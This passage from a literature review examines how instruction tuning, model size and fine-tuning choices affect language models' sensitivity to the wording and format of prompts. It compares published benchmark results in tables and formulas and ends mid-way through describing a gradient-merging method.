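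Every prompt in the definition experiment also included two correct solved examples, from which a model can often work out the task, so these results do not show that the definitions were useless. Alpaca, which had not trained on this collection, relied more on the content of the definitions. The shortened definitions lowered its classification accuracy from 45.1% to 41.7% and its score on text-generation tasks from 44.4 to 34.8.

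In *Robustness of Learning from Task Instructions*, Gu, Zhao and colleagues (2022) tuned T5 on intact Super-NaturalInstructions data, then damaged the instructions at test time. They scored the model's generated answers by exact match. The table shows accuracy on held-out entailment tasks.

| Instruction | 3 billion, no examples | 3 billion, two examples | 11 billion, two examples |
|---|---|---|---|
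| Original | 40.1% | 46.6% | 64.5% |
| Sentences in random order | 40.0% | 45.2% | 64.1% |
| Common function words removed | 31.6% | 44.5% | 61.8% |
| Words in random order | 8.6% | 41.5% | 56.1% |
| Another task's instruction | 1.2% | 28.3% | 48.3% |

Without examples, the model in Gu and colleagues' test depended heavily on its instruction, and another task's instruction reduced its accuracy almost to zero. But T0, which Webson and Pavlick tested, often did well when asked the wrong question. The scoring method probably explains part of the difference. Webson and Pavlick used option scoring, so even a misled model gave a valid answer. In Gu and colleagues' test, an instruction for another task could lead the model to write a different kind of answer. Both results would make sense if tuned models pick up the answer format from the instruction more reliably than they pick up the question.

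Solved examples prevented most of the damage, but a wrong instruction still lowered performance by 18 points at 3 billion parameters and 16 at 11 billion.

### Seen and unseen wordings

In *Evaluating the Zero-shot Robustness of Instruction-tuned Language Models*, Sun, Shaib and Wallace (2023) studied the effect of rewording instructions without changing the task. They asked 36 graduate students in NLP to write instructions as they would for a tuned model, then compared these unseen wordings with templates from each model's training data. They tested the models on MMLU and 14 tasks from BIG-bench, a large collection of language tasks, using option scoring and no examples.

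The table gives four groups of tasks equal weight in its averages, as Sun and colleagues do. The rows for the three smallest models are calculated from their task-level results.

| Model | Seen wordings | Unseen wordings | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5, 80 million | 34.1% | 35.3% | +1.2 |
| Flan-T5, 250 million | 41.4% | 40.9% | −0.5 |
| Flan-T5, 780 million | 50.2% | 43.9% | −6.2 |
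| Flan-T5, 3 billion | 57.3% | 54.2% | −3.1 |
| Flan-T5, 11 billion | 61.4% | 59.2% | −2.2 |
| T0++, 11 billion | 52.6% | 49.8% | −2.8 |
| Alpaca, 7 billion | 44.1% | 38.5% | −5.6 |
| Alpaca, 13 billion | 49.1% | 43.9% | −5.2 |

The paper's text reports an average loss of over five points and a loss of 6.9 points for the largest Flan-T5. These figures are larger than those in its main results, where the five models listed lose 3.8 points on average and the largest Flan-T5 loses 2.2.

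A few tasks account for most of the losses. About three quarters of the drop for both Alpaca models comes from VitaminC, an inference-like task in which the model checks a claim against evidence. Alpaca 7B fell from 51.4% to 18.1% on it, well below the roughly 33% expected from guessing among three labels, which suggests a strong label bias under the new wordings. Most of T0++'s loss comes from WinoWhy, a task about explaining what pronouns refer to, where it fell from 99.6% to 60.9%. On MMLU, only Alpaca 7B lost a point or more.

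Performance also varied more between wordings when the wordings were new. For the largest Flan-T5, the standard deviation rose from 2.1 to 5.2 points, so a single new instruction could reduce performance by much more than the average loss.

Sun and colleagues conclude that scale did not reduce the gap, at least up to 11 billion parameters. The gap does shrink from 780 million parameters upwards, but VitaminC alone accounts for 4.5 of the 6.2 points lost at 780 million. The two smallest models score so poorly on many tasks that their scores have little room to fall. These results do not show a clear effect of size in either direction.

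### Whether the unseen wordings are simply worse

Models may have scored lower on the students' unseen instructions because these were vaguer than the published ones, rather than because the models depend on familiar templates. If so, people might have done worse with them too.

Sun and colleagues' best control is a familiar but wrong instruction. On seven BIG-bench datasets, they gave the largest Flan-T5 a training template for a different task with the same answer format. The model scored 57.4% with this template, 56.8% with the students' instructions and 56.4% with instructions written by the tasks' designers. It scored 60.4% with the closest correct template from training.

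The wrong template's lead of 0.6 points is better described as a tie than as wrong instructions beating right ones, which is how the researchers present it, and the template was ahead of the students' instructions on only four of the seven datasets. Even a tie is hard to explain by the quality of the instructions, because a template for the wrong task should do worse than any reasonable description of the right one. Familiarity seems to have made up for the wrong meaning. But the model did not ignore meaning, since accuracy fell to 30.0% when the researchers negated the closest template, telling the model not to do the task.

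Another control is to check new wordings carefully. Gu and colleagues had three graduate students each rewrite the instructions for 23 held-out tasks, and two checkers had to approve every version. With solved examples in the prompt, scores changed by less than one point on average across the 12 task categories at both model sizes. The 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy on entailment rose from 44.8% to 52.7%. Evidently, rewriting by students need not make an instruction worse. But even the original instructions for these tasks were new to the model, so this experiment does not compare familiar wordings with unfamiliar ones.

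Ni, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Robustness to Instructions of Large Language Models*, held the test items constant instead. They took sentences that mention two people or organisations and asked for the relation between them, either as a familiar multiple-choice question or as an unfamiliar relation-extraction task. The unfamiliar form lowered the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, by about 10 points for Flan-T5 with 11 billion parameters and 3 points with 3 billion. But the multiple-choice form states each relation in a sentence, whereas the unfamiliar form uses codes such as "per:schools_attended" and may well be harder, so the objection about quality is stronger here.

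Adding a solved example doesn't show whether models do worse because an instruction is vague or because it is unfamiliar, since an example would help in both cases. Sun and colleagues report that one example narrowed the gap somewhat. But for the largest Flan-T5, their task-level results imply a gap of roughly two points with or without the example.

Testing a base checkpoint on both sets of wordings, with solved examples, would be more informative. If its performance dropped as much as the tuned model's, the new wordings would probably be worse instructions. Researchers could also swap templates between models, giving Alpaca the Flan templates and Flan-T5 the Alpaca ones, so that each wording is familiar to one model and new to the other. None of these studies reports either comparison.

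### Superfluous words

Another way to avoid the objection is to keep a suitable instruction and add words that should make no difference. In *Superfluous Instruction*, Suzuki, Sakai and colleagues (2025) added phrases such as "without generating irrelevant summaries" to the request to answer a question. They combined ten synonyms of "unrelated" with eight nouns to make 80 instructions.

They chose nouns that are frequent in the original FLAN templates and closely tied to particular tasks, such as "hypotheses", "articles" and "questions". As a control, they used the same phrase with seven nouns that scored low on this measure, such as "opinions". They tested three models trained on FLAN data on MMLU and on BBH, a set of 23 difficult BIG-bench tasks, without giving the models any examples. The table shows average accuracy.

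| Test | Instruction | Flan-T5, 3 billion | Flan-T5, 11 billion | Flan-UL2, 20 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Standard | 47.1% | 52.5% | 53.1% |
| MMLU | With low-scoring nouns | 46.9% | 47.7% | 48.8% |
| MMLU | With task-related nouns | 46.3% | 46.9% | 37.1% |
| BBH | Standard | 33.7% | 41.0% | 34.5% |
| BBH | With low-scoring nouns | 28.6% | 34.1% | 25.0% |
| BBH | With task-related nouns | 27.3% | 30.7% | 16.7% |

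The added phrase lowered every score. For the two Flan-T5 models, most of the loss occurred even with the control nouns, so the awkward phrase itself was mainly responsible. Only Flan-UL2 did much worse with task-related nouns than with control nouns, losing 16 points on MMLU rather than 4.

The control was imperfect because Suzuki and colleagues scored the nouns on the original FLAN templates, while the models had trained on the larger Flan 2022 collection. "Definitions" counted as a low-scoring noun but is common in the newer templates, and it lowered Flan-UL2's MMLU accuracy by 9.3 points. This exception fits the idea that words familiar from training lower accuracy, so the control may understate their effect.

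Some of these words seem to have changed the form of the answer. When the added phrase contained "questions", Flan-UL2 scored about 18% on MMLU, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Suzuki and colleagues required an exact match, so many replies were probably not valid options. In a BBH task about sports, the 11-billion-parameter Flan-T5 often replied with an option such as "(II)" instead of "yes" or "no". The task's prompts contain the word "plausible", which also appears in a FLAN template for a multiple-choice task. The superfluous phrase improved accuracy on the sports task because it led the model to give more yes-or-no answers.

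The losses grew with model size, but this doesn't establish that size was the cause, because only three models were tested and Flan-UL2 was pretrained differently from the Flan-T5 models. Suzuki and colleagues did not test the untuned versions, which might also have performed worse with the same phrases added. Testing both versions with option scoring would show whether tuning caused the problem, and whether the added phrases changed which answer the model preferred or only how it worded the answer.

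## Sensitivity to format and paraphrase before and after tuning

Choi points out that low prompt sensitivity in a tuned model does not show how tuning changed that sensitivity. Several studies have measured sensitivity before and after tuning, and their conclusions conflict. Tuned models are usually more stable than their base versions when only the template around a multiple-choice question changes, but their response probabilities often shift more than the base versions' do when the wording of an open question changes.

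### The spread in accuracy across formats

Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, varied formatting that carries no meaning, such as line breaks, capital letters, the separator after a word like "Passage", and the style of option labels. The words stayed the same. For a set of equivalent formats *p*₁, …, *p*ₙ, they measured

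spread = max acc(*p*ᵢ) − min acc(*p*ᵢ),

where acc(*p*ᵢ) is the model's accuracy with format *p*ᵢ.

One study tested models on 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks, using option scoring and prompts with one or five solved examples. It tried ten random formats per task and measured the spread in accuracy between the best and worst formats. The median spread was 7.5 points, and the largest, from Llama 2 13B, was 76. A fifth of the tasks had a spread of at least 15 points in every Llama 2 setting.

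Small formatting changes could greatly affect accuracy. In a task where the model identifies which of four kinds of stereotype a passage contains, removing the colons after "passage" and "answer" raised accuracy from 4.3% to 82.6%. Guessing would score about 25%, so the colons probably made the model favour a label that was rarely correct. Neither format was consistently easier, since the version with colons did better in a parallel list of results scored by generated text, at 61.2% against 33.2%.

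Spread remained large in all three sizes of Llama 2, from 7 to 70 billion parameters. It is harder to tell whether spread grew or shrank with size, because the 70B model's median of 17.1 points with one example comes from a search of 320 formats, and trying more formats can only widen the gap between the best and the worst. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (Sadrieh, 2026) cites a result for tuned models: the standard deviation across prompts rose slightly with size, from 0.133 for Llama 2 7B Chat to 0.156 for the 70B version, even though average performance improved.

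The only matched pair in the format study was Falcon 7B and Falcon 7B Instruct. Sclar and colleagues conclude that tuning did not eliminate the spread, but they present the comparison only as a chart and do not report whether the spread shrank. Tuning changed which formats worked better. When one format beat another on the base model, it also did so on the tuned model 61% of the time, not much more than the 50% expected by chance. A format chosen for one checkpoint may therefore disadvantage the other.

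Scoring by generated text raised the median spread to between 12 and 28 points, depending on the model. With this scoring, both Falcon models' accuracy had a correlation above 0.93 with the share of replies that were valid answers. Much of this larger spread came from whether the model answered in an acceptable form, which fits Hua and colleagues' finding that scoring can inflate prompt sensitivity.

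### Changes in the probability of a response

Accuracy misses some kinds of instability. A model that gives a different wrong answer to each version of a question has the same accuracy as one that repeats a single wrong answer. Chatterjee, Renduchintala and colleagues (2024), in *POSIX*, proposed an index that ignores correctness and measures how much the probability of a response depends on the version of the prompt. For *N* equivalent prompts,

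ψ = (1/(*N*(*N* − 1))) Σᵢ Σⱼ (1/*L*ⱼ) |ln (*P*(*y*ⱼ | *x*ᵢ) / *P*(*y*ⱼ | *x*ⱼ))|,

where *y*ⱼ is the model's response to prompt *x*ⱼ and *L*ⱼ is the number of tokens in that response. POSIX is the average of ψ over a dataset.

Suppose a model answers "B" to two versions of a question, with probability 0.9 for one and 0.45 for the other. Then ψ = ln 2, or about 0.69, even though the answer is the same. A POSIX of 0.69 means that changing the prompt typically doubles or halves each token's probability.

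Chatterjee and colleagues tested four pairs of base and tuned models on MMLU and on 5,000 open questions from Alpaca, with no solved examples in the prompt. For each question they made 20 versions with spelling errors, 20 with different templates, and 20 paraphrases written by GPT-3.5. They also tuned Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B on FLAN alone, because the released chat versions had also gone through preference training. The table shows POSIX before and after tuning, and a fall means the model became less sensitive.

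| Model and tuning | MMLU, spelling | MMLU, template | MMLU, paraphrase | Alpaca, spelling | Alpaca, template | Alpaca, paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, chat | 0.08 → 0.08 | 1.12 → 0.81 | 0.16 → 0.14 | 0.15 → 0.25 | 0.20 → 0.16 | 0.25 → 0.66 |
| Llama 3 8B, instruct | 0.09 → 0.09 | 1.11 → 1.05 | 0.11 → 0.13 | 0.12 → 0.18 | 0.15 → 0.15 | 0.25 → 0.41 |
| Mistral 7B, instruct | 0.07 → 0.11 | 1.22 → 1.46 | 0.11 → 0.13 | 0.18 → 0.20 | 0.22 → 0.12 | 0.24 → 0.30 |
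| OLMo 7B, instruct | 0.20 → 0.53 | 1.67 → 1.50 | 0.19 → 0.83 | 0.36 → 0.65 | 0.37 → 0.19 | 0.28 → 0.63 |
| Llama 2 7B, FLAN only | 0.08 → 0.11 | 1.12 → 0.23 | 0.16 → 0.16 | 0.15 → 0.32 | 0.20 → 0.17 | 0.25 → 0.27 |
| Mistral 7B, FLAN only | 0.07 → 0.14 | 1.22 → 0.67 | 0.11 → 0.19 | 0.18 → 0.28 | 0.22 → 0.16 | 0.24 → 0.28 |

On MMLU, the released tuned models were less sensitive to templates than their base versions, except for Mistral. The tuned models were generally more sensitive to spelling errors and paraphrases. Chatterjee and colleagues report that tuned models were especially sensitive on open questions, but this is true only for spelling errors and paraphrases, since tuning did not increase template sensitivity on Alpaca for any model.

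FLAN tuning reduced template sensitivity on MMLU by 80% for Llama 2 and 45% for Mistral. Chatterjee and colleagues suggest this is because FLAN contains many multiple-choice questions in varied templates. FLAN tuning did not make either model less sensitive to paraphrases. On Alpaca, it increased Llama 2's paraphrase sensitivity only from 0.25 to 0.27, while the chat version reached 0.66. Most of the chat version's increase must therefore come from something else in its training, which could be the conversational data, the preference training, or both.

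On BBH, however, tuning made four of five pairs more sensitive to template changes. Mistral was again the exception, but this time its sensitivity fell, from 0.97 to 0.54.

### One example, and the effect of size

These comparisons were zero-shot, which often puts base models at a disadvantage. Chatterjee and colleagues repeated the MMLU test with solved examples for Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B. With one example, base Llama 2's sensitivity to paraphrase fell from 0.16 to 0.04 and the chat version's fell from 0.14 to 0.06, which made the base model the more stable of the two. The chat version was still less sensitive to template changes, at 0.36 against 0.51 for the base model.

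The change was much greater for Mistral. One example reduced the base model's template sensitivity from 1.22 to 0.20, but the tuned model's fell only from 1.46 to 1.39, and was still 1.10 with three examples. This is the study's clearest case of a tuned model depending on format. But the published templates contain no chat markers, so Mistral Instruct might be more stable in the format it was tuned on.

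The effect of size was inconsistent. Increasing Llama 2 from 7 to 13 billion parameters made both the base and chat versions more stable under spelling errors and paraphrases, but slightly more sensitive to templates on MMLU. The 7-billion-parameter OLMo was about twice as sensitive on MMLU as the 1-billion-parameter version under all three kinds of change. The smaller OLMo may have been less sensitive because it spread its probability almost evenly over the options, and so had little preference among them that a change of template could disturb.

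Chatterjee, Renduchintala and colleagues (2025) later tested supervised tuning without preference training. In *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization*, they tuned five base models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on three instruction datasets and measured POSIX with variants of Alpaca prompts. Ordinary supervised tuning often left a model more sensitive than its base version, and did so for Llama 3 8B with all three datasets. Preference training therefore cannot be the only cause of the higher sensitivity on open questions.

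### Interactions between words

Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, looked for changes in how a model combines the words of a question. They took the log-odds of the correct answer as the model's score *v* and recalculated it with different words masked. The interaction among a set of words *S* is

*I*(*S*) = Σ (−1)^(|*S*| − |*S′*|) *v*(*S′*),

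where the sum runs over every subset *S′* of *S*, and *v*(*S′*) is the score when only the words in *S′* are visible.

In "He is a green hand", "green hand" means a beginner. Suppose the score for that meaning is 0 with every word masked, 0.2 with only "green" visible, 0.1 with only "hand" visible, and 1.5 with both visible. The interaction is 1.5 − 0.2 − 0.1 + 0 = 1.2, which is the part of the score that depends on having both words. The full method also includes interactions that apply when any one of several words is present.

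An interaction should stay about the same when the template changes. Qin and colleagues therefore rescaled the interactions, kept those that were large under at least one of two templates *T* and *T′*, and averaged their relative change:

IPS = mean of |*I*(*T*) − *I*(*T′*)| / ((|*I*(*T*)| + |*I*(*T′*)|)/2).

Their example is a question about which of four animals does not lay eggs. When they changed "Answers" to "ANSWERS", the model switched from the correct option, dogs, to a wrong one. The interaction between "lay" and "eggs" fell only from 0.62 to 0.61 and contributes about 0.03 to the average. The interaction among "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs" fell from 0.52 to −0.06 and contributes 2, the maximum.

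Any interaction that changes sign contributes 2, even if it ends up barely below zero. IPS can therefore be high for a model whose answers rarely change. Across 50 open models, IPS ranged from 1.27 to 1.75, and most of the large interactions were unstable even when the answer stayed the same. However, models with higher IPS tended to give less consistent answers.

Qin and colleagues tested the models on MMLU and ARC with five templates that differed in capital letters, separators and option markers. In their published scores, 14 of 15 tuned models have a lower IPS than their base versions, by 0.09 on average across all 15 pairs. The exception is OLMoE, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. Larger models also usually score lower, as in the Llama 2 family:

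| Llama 2 size | Base IPS | Chat IPS |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 1.716 | 1.691 |
| 13 billion | 1.628 | 1.541 |
| 70 billion | 1.507 | 1.433 |

Increasing the base model from 7 to 70 billion parameters lowered IPS by 0.21, while tuning the 7-billion-parameter model lowered it by only 0.03. But larger models are not always less sensitive. OLMo 2 models with 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters have almost identical scores, and the first OLMo is more sensitive at 7 billion parameters than at 1 billion, as it was on MMLU when measured with POSIX.

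Both tuning and size mainly stabilised interactions among few words, which were already the most stable, and made little difference to interactions among many words. "Few" means up to a third of the words in the question and options, so even the unstable four-word interaction in the 13-word eggs question counts as few. If inference items behave the same way, tuning may help least with judgements that depend on a whole sentence.

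Qin and colleagues attribute the difference between checkpoints to supervised fine-tuning, but released instruct models have often had preference or reinforcement training too. The conclusion also depends on using IPS to describe the models' internal processing. When Qin and colleagues instead compared final hidden states across prompts by cosine similarity, the tuned version was more stable in only 7 of the 15 pairs. They consider hidden states too coarse because these have no direct mathematical link to the answer, which is a reasonable argument for IPS.

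### Consistency across paraphrases and facts

*Does Instruction Tuning Make LLMs More Consistent?* (Fierro, Li and Søgaard, 2024) compares LLaMA 7B with ten versions of it, each tuned on a different instruction dataset. One research group had trained all ten in the same way, so differences between them should mostly reflect the data.

On MMLU, the base model's accuracy varied by 1.6 points across three wordings of the instruction. The tuned models' accuracy varied by 0.2 to 1.1 points, although they were also more accurate. These spreads are much smaller than Sclar and colleagues' median spread of 7.5 points, but three similar instructions are a far milder test than ten formats.

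For factual consistency, Fierro and colleagues used pairs such as "X was born in Y" and "X is originally from Y". They filled in the subject, had the model predict the missing object, and measured

consistency = share of paraphrase comparisons with the same top prediction.

LLaMA scored 81.9%, and the tuned models scored between 80.5% and 84.8%. Six of the ten tuned models improved by more than 1.4 points, the threshold the researchers used for a meaningful difference. The one tuned on Flan 2022 data gained only 0.4 points, so training on many instruction templates did not make its factual predictions noticeably more stable. The prompts also differed, since the base model completed text that began with phrases such as "Everyone knows that", whereas the tuned models received an instruction to complete the sentence.

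A third test is closer to challenge sets because it rewords the test sentences. Fierro and colleagues fine-tuned every model on four tasks, including SNLI and RTE, then measured how often its answer stayed the same after a paraphrase. Averaged over the tasks, consistency was 84.7% for LLaMA and between 84.8% and 89.4% for the ten instruction-tuned models. Eight of the ten were more consistent than LLaMA on SNLI, and eight were on RTE. Nine were less consistent than LLaMA on a task about whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences.

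The tuned models also did better on average when a negation should have reversed the answer, but on SNLI, six of the ten did slightly worse than LLaMA. Fierro and colleagues conclude that tuning improves consistency in almost every case. The averages support this conclusion better than the results on individual tasks do.

In the same study, Flan-T5 was more consistent than T5 on facts and across MMLU instructions. But tuning left Falcon's MMLU spread at 3.8 points and lowered its factual consistency from 76.2% to 72.2%. Both Falcon checkpoints scored about 25% on MMLU, which is chance, so their spread there is a poor measure of how reliably they use knowledge.

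### Why the studies disagree

The POSIX and IPS results agree better when the comparison is limited to template changes on multiple-choice questions. Tuning lowered both measures for Llama 2 at 7 and 13 billion parameters, Llama 3 8B and OLMo 7B. The studies disagree about Mistral 7B, but they may have used different releases of it.

The two studies disagree more clearly on reworded open questions. Qin and colleagues repeated their experiment on such questions, with paraphrases and reordered instructions, and again found lower sensitivity after tuning, but Chatterjee and colleagues found higher sensitivity for every released tuned model. The changes and the task were similar in both studies, so the disagreement more likely comes from the measures. IPS compares the effects of particular words on the score for the correct answer, while POSIX compares the probability of the model's own response,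 which was 30 tokens long in this test.

POSIX therefore counts a change in wording as instability even when the advice is the same. For example, one Alpaca question asks for the best way to store fresh berries, and a model could reply "Keep them dry in the fridge" to one version and "Refrigerate them without washing" to another. If tuning concentrates the model's probability on fewer replies, the reply to one version will become very unlikely under the other, and POSIX will rise without any loss of quality. Multiple-choice questions limit this problem because they have few valid answers.

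Some of the paraphrases also change the request. "How much do you know about Buddhism?" asks about the extent of the model's knowledge, whereas its paraphrase, "Can you share your knowledge of Buddhism with me?", asks for the knowledge itself. A model that follows instructions well should answer the two differently, so the tuned models' higher POSIX on open questions may come partly from following instructions more closely.

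Accuracy has the opposite weakness, since gains on some items can cancel losses on others. Sadrieh measured how much of the variation in individual results comes from the combination of a phrasing and an example, rather than from some phrasings being better overall. In four models, the combination accounted for 54% of the variation on average and over 70% on ANLI. A spread of 0.3 points on MMLU could therefore hide many changed answers. Weber and colleagues' kappa results avoid this problem, and Alpaca also did better than LLaMA on that measure.

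### What remains of the brittleness claim

In most matched pairs, tuning made models less sensitive to template changes on multiple-choice questions, which is evidence against the broad claim that tuning makes models more dependent on format. FLAN tuning alone produced some of the largest improvements, but this may be because the test resembled FLAN's own templates. Testing the FLAN-tuned models on templates unlike any in their training data would show how far the improvement extends.

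The evidence supports only narrower versions of the claim that tuning makes models more sensitive to format and paraphrase. Tuned models can still lose many points of accuracy when only punctuation changes, and some, such as Mistral Instruct on MMLU, are much more sensitive than a base model given one example. On BBH, most tuned models were more sensitive to templates than their base versions. The evidence that tuned models are more sensitive to paraphrases of open questions is weaker, because POSIX cannot distinguish a worse answer from a differently worded one. Human markers could settle this by judging whether each pair of prompts asks for the same thing and whether each pair of replies gives the same answer.

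Scale does not reliably remove this sensitivity either. It lowered IPS in several families but had mixed effects on POSIX, and Llama 2 models still had large accuracy spreads. None of these matched-pair comparisons used HANS, ANLI or PAWS, so they do not show whether a model that is stable across templates also avoids the heuristics those sets target.

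## Fine-tuning experiments that change one ingredient

Comparing released base and tuned checkpoints cannot show which part of the training made a model more or less sensitive to wording. Four studies from 2024 to 2026 trained copies of the same model and changed one thing at a time. Training on the tested task made small models much less sensitive, even when the training data used only one wording. Adding more wordings or modifying the loss usually helped less, and one of the largest improvements nearly disappears under a different scoring method.

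### One task and one fixed instruction

Choi tested whether a model that learns a task from one instruction can still do it when the instruction is worded differently. Choi trained Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters to judge whether a passage answers a search query, using 10,000 query-passage pairs labelled "Relevant" or "Irrelevant". At test time, the models ranked 100 passages per query by the difference in log-probability between the two labels, so the form of a written answer could not affect the result.

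The score, nDCG@10, is 1 when the most relevant passages fill the top ten places in the right order. Choi measured it with ten paraphrased instructions not used in training and defined the model's sensitivity, *S*, as the standard deviation of the scores. One training instruction was a short request to judge whether the passage answers the query. The other added a detailed definition of relevance, which excluded passages that merely touch on the topic. The results after training are averages over three runs.

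| Qwen3 size | *S* before | *S* after, short instruction | *S* after, detailed instruction | Mean score before | Mean score after, short / detailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 0.0905 | 0.0265 | 0.0299 | 0.37 | 0.52 / 0.50 |
| 4 billion | 0.0332 | 0.0143 | 0.0152 | 0.64 | 0.72 / 0.71 |
| 8 billion | 0.0126 | 0.0086 | 0.0189 | 0.71 | 0.74 / 0.73 |

Sensitivity to prompt wording fell by 54% to 71% in the two smaller models. Before training, the smallest model scored 0.20 with the prompt "Does the passage answer the query?" and 0.48 with its best wording. Training with the short instruction raised the score for that prompt to 0.48 but the best-wording score only to 0.54, so most of the gain in stability came from higher scores on the worst wordings.

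At 8 billion parameters, neither change in sensitivity is distinguishable from zero, but the difference between the two training instructions is. Sensitivity was 0.0103 higher after training on the detailed instruction than on the short one (95% confidence interval 0.0021 to 0.0173), and the difference had the same sign in all three runs. A third instruction, intermediate in detail, gave almost the same result as the detailed one. After training on the detailed instruction, the model's scores rose for eight of the ten test wordings and fell for two, including "Does the passage answer the query?" The model may have come to rely on the definition that this short question leaves out. However, the training instructions differ in both length and explicitness, and Choi does not attribute the effect to either.

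Two models of similar size, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B, gave mixed results. Gemma's sensitivity fell from 0.0086 to 0.0059 with the short instruction and only to 0.0083 with the detailed one, but the difference between the instructions could be due to chance. Mistral hardly changed with either instruction. It started out more sensitive than Qwen3 8B, so a lack of room for improvement does not explain why larger models gained so little.

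Choi calls the starting checkpoints pretrained, but all of them were already instruction-tuned when released. The experiment therefore shows what training on one task adds to instruction tuning, but not how instruction tuning changes a base model.

A second experiment, on product search, compared free generation with option scoring in Qwen3 8B. Under free generation, sensitivity rose from 0.0121 to 0.0141 or 0.0171, depending on the training instruction. Under option scoring, it changed from 0.0136 to 0.0119 or 0.0138. These differences are at most half a percentage point of accuracy and have no confidence intervals.

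The ten test wordings in this experiment included the training instructions, which inflates the measured sensitivity. After training on the first instruction, the model scored 70.3% with that wording and between 65.7% and 68.3% with the other nine. If the trained wording is left out of the published averages, sensitivity under free generation falls from about 0.012 to 0.008 instead of rising. For the other training instruction, sensitivity still rises when its wording is left out. The published figures do differ between scoring methods, but they are weak evidence that training made the model's written answers less stable.

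### How much each token counts

In their 2025 study of the instruction-tuning loss, which normally covers only the response, Chatterjee and colleagues gave the prompt and the response separate weights:

*L* = −(1/*N*) Σ [*λ*ₚ Σ ln *P*(prompt token) + *λ*ᵣ Σ ln *P*(response token)].

The outer sum runs over training examples, each token's probability is conditional on the tokens before it, and *N* is the number of tokens with a non-zero weight. The usual loss has *λ*ₚ = 0 and *λ*ᵣ = 1. With both weights at 1, tuning simply continues pretraining on instruction data.

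The researchers tried 35 combinations of weights on each of 15 pairings of base model and dataset, producing 525 tuned models, and measured sensitivity with POSIX. The usual loss gave the lowest sensitivity in only one pairing. That count means little by itself, because if all 35 settings were equally good, each would be expected to win fewer than one of the 15 pairings. The consistent reduction in sensitivity from lower response weights is more informative, because the usual loss often left models such as Llama 3 8B more sensitive than their base versions.

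Chatterjee and colleagues suspect that giving the response full weight in the loss makes a model overfit to common patterns of reply. They also found that training with the usual loss lowered the probability the model assigned to prompts, while the probability of the correct responses stayed about the same in every model family they examined except Mistral. A model that predicts prompts poorly might also understand them poorly, but they did not test that link.

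Alternatively, a low response weight may simply keep the tuned model closer to its base version. With less training on responses, the model should concentrate less probability on particular replies, which would lower POSIX even if it understood the request no better. Stopping ordinary tuning early would be a useful control, since it also limits how far the model moves from its base version.

Across five benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and instruction-following, models usually did best with a prompt weight of up to 0.5 and a response weight of 0.5 or more, rather than with the lowest response weights. The researchers therefore recommend a moderate response weight as a compromise. The best weights improved average performance by 6.55% relative to the usual loss. That figure is optimistic, because the researchers picked the best of 35 settings for each pairing on the same benchmarks they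 used to measure the gain. The gain was below 5% in nine of the 15 pairings.

### Training two wordings to look alike inside the model

A loss can also reward a model for representing two wordings of a request the same way. In *Contrastive Instruction Tuning*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2024) further trained Alpaca, an instruction-tuned model, on 52,000 examples from 25 FLAN datasets. They gave each example a second wording, taken from FLAN's other templates for the same dataset.

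Let *h* be the model's hidden state at the last token of an example, including its answer. The state for the same example under the second wording is *h*⁺. The states *h*ⱼ⁻ come from examples that have the same instruction as the first but a different input and a different answer. The added loss is

*L*_c = −ln [exp(sim(*h*, *h*⁺)/*τ*) / (exp(sim(*h*, *h*⁺)/*τ*) + Σⱼ exp(sim(*h*, *h*ⱼ⁻)/*τ*))],

where sim is cosine similarity and *τ* is 0.05. It is small when the two wordings of one example have similar states and the other examples have different ones. For an inference dataset, this pulls together two ways of asking whether a sentence pair is an entailment, and pushes away another pair that has a different label. Yan and colleagues added this term to the usual loss, scaled to about the same size and with a cap on its weight.

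Their control is a copy of Alpaca trained on the same examples and wordings but with only the usual loss. They tested all three models on ten ordinary language-understanding datasets with instructions from PromptBench, a benchmark that damages or rewords the instruction. The table shows average accuracy.

| Model | Clean | Typos | Replaced words | Random string added | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
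| Alpaca | 52.0% | 46.3% | 45.0% | 50.4% | 52.7% |
| Further tuned, usual loss | 69.2% | 65.6% | 63.1% | 65.8% | 67.9% |
| Further tuned, contrastive loss | 71.1% | 69.4% | 67.5% | 68.8% | 69.4% |

Further training with the usual loss raised accuracy by 17 points on average. The contrastive term added another 2.9 points by these figures, although the paper reports 2.5, so most of the improvement came from the data. The training data included the tested tasks, so part of the 17-point gain came from practice at those tasks rather than from resistance to changes in the instruction.

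The contrastive term helped most with replaced words and typos, even though the model had seen only paraphrases in training. Its effect also varied by task. The standard deviation of accuracy across instructions fell from 11.0 to 5.9 points on paraphrase detection and from 9.2 to 3.9 on judging grammar. On natural language inference it fell only from 3.7 to 3.5, and accuracy rose by 1.7 points. Yan and colleagues suggest that hidden states may not capture the relation between a premise and a hypothesis directly enough for the contrastive term to improve how they represent it.

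### Many wordings and conflicting gradients

Sadrieh compared these approaches on the same data, starting from true base checkpoints of Llama 3.2 1B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 0.6B and Qwen3 8B. As in the T0 experiments, Sadrieh trained each model on a range of tasks with human-written templates and tested it on held-out tasks, including ANLI, RTE and CB.

The main measure of robustness follows individual items. If *s*ₗ is the score on an item under template *l* and *s̄* the item's average over its *k* templates, its variance is

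*v* = (1/*k*) Σ (*s*ₗ − *s̄*)².

For answers that are either right or wrong, *v* is 0 when every template gives the same result and 0.25 when half of them give a right answer. Sadrieh averaged *v* over items that the model got right under at least one template, so that consistent failure would not count as robustness. The scores measured how much the model's written answers overlapped with the reference answers.

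Sadrieh's own method deals with conflicts between templates during training. When a batch contains the same items under several templates, each template produces its own gradient, the direction in which the parameters should move. In Llama 3.2 1B, at least two templates pushed in opposite directions on 57% of the parameters. Five unrelated gradients would do so on about 94%, so the templates mostly agreed, but ordinary averaging still lost a fifth of the gradients' size. Prompt-TIES replaces the average with three steps:

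1. Set the smallest 20% of the entries in each template's gradient to zero.
2. For each parameter, choose the direction with the larger total push across templates.
3. Average only the entries that point in that direction.

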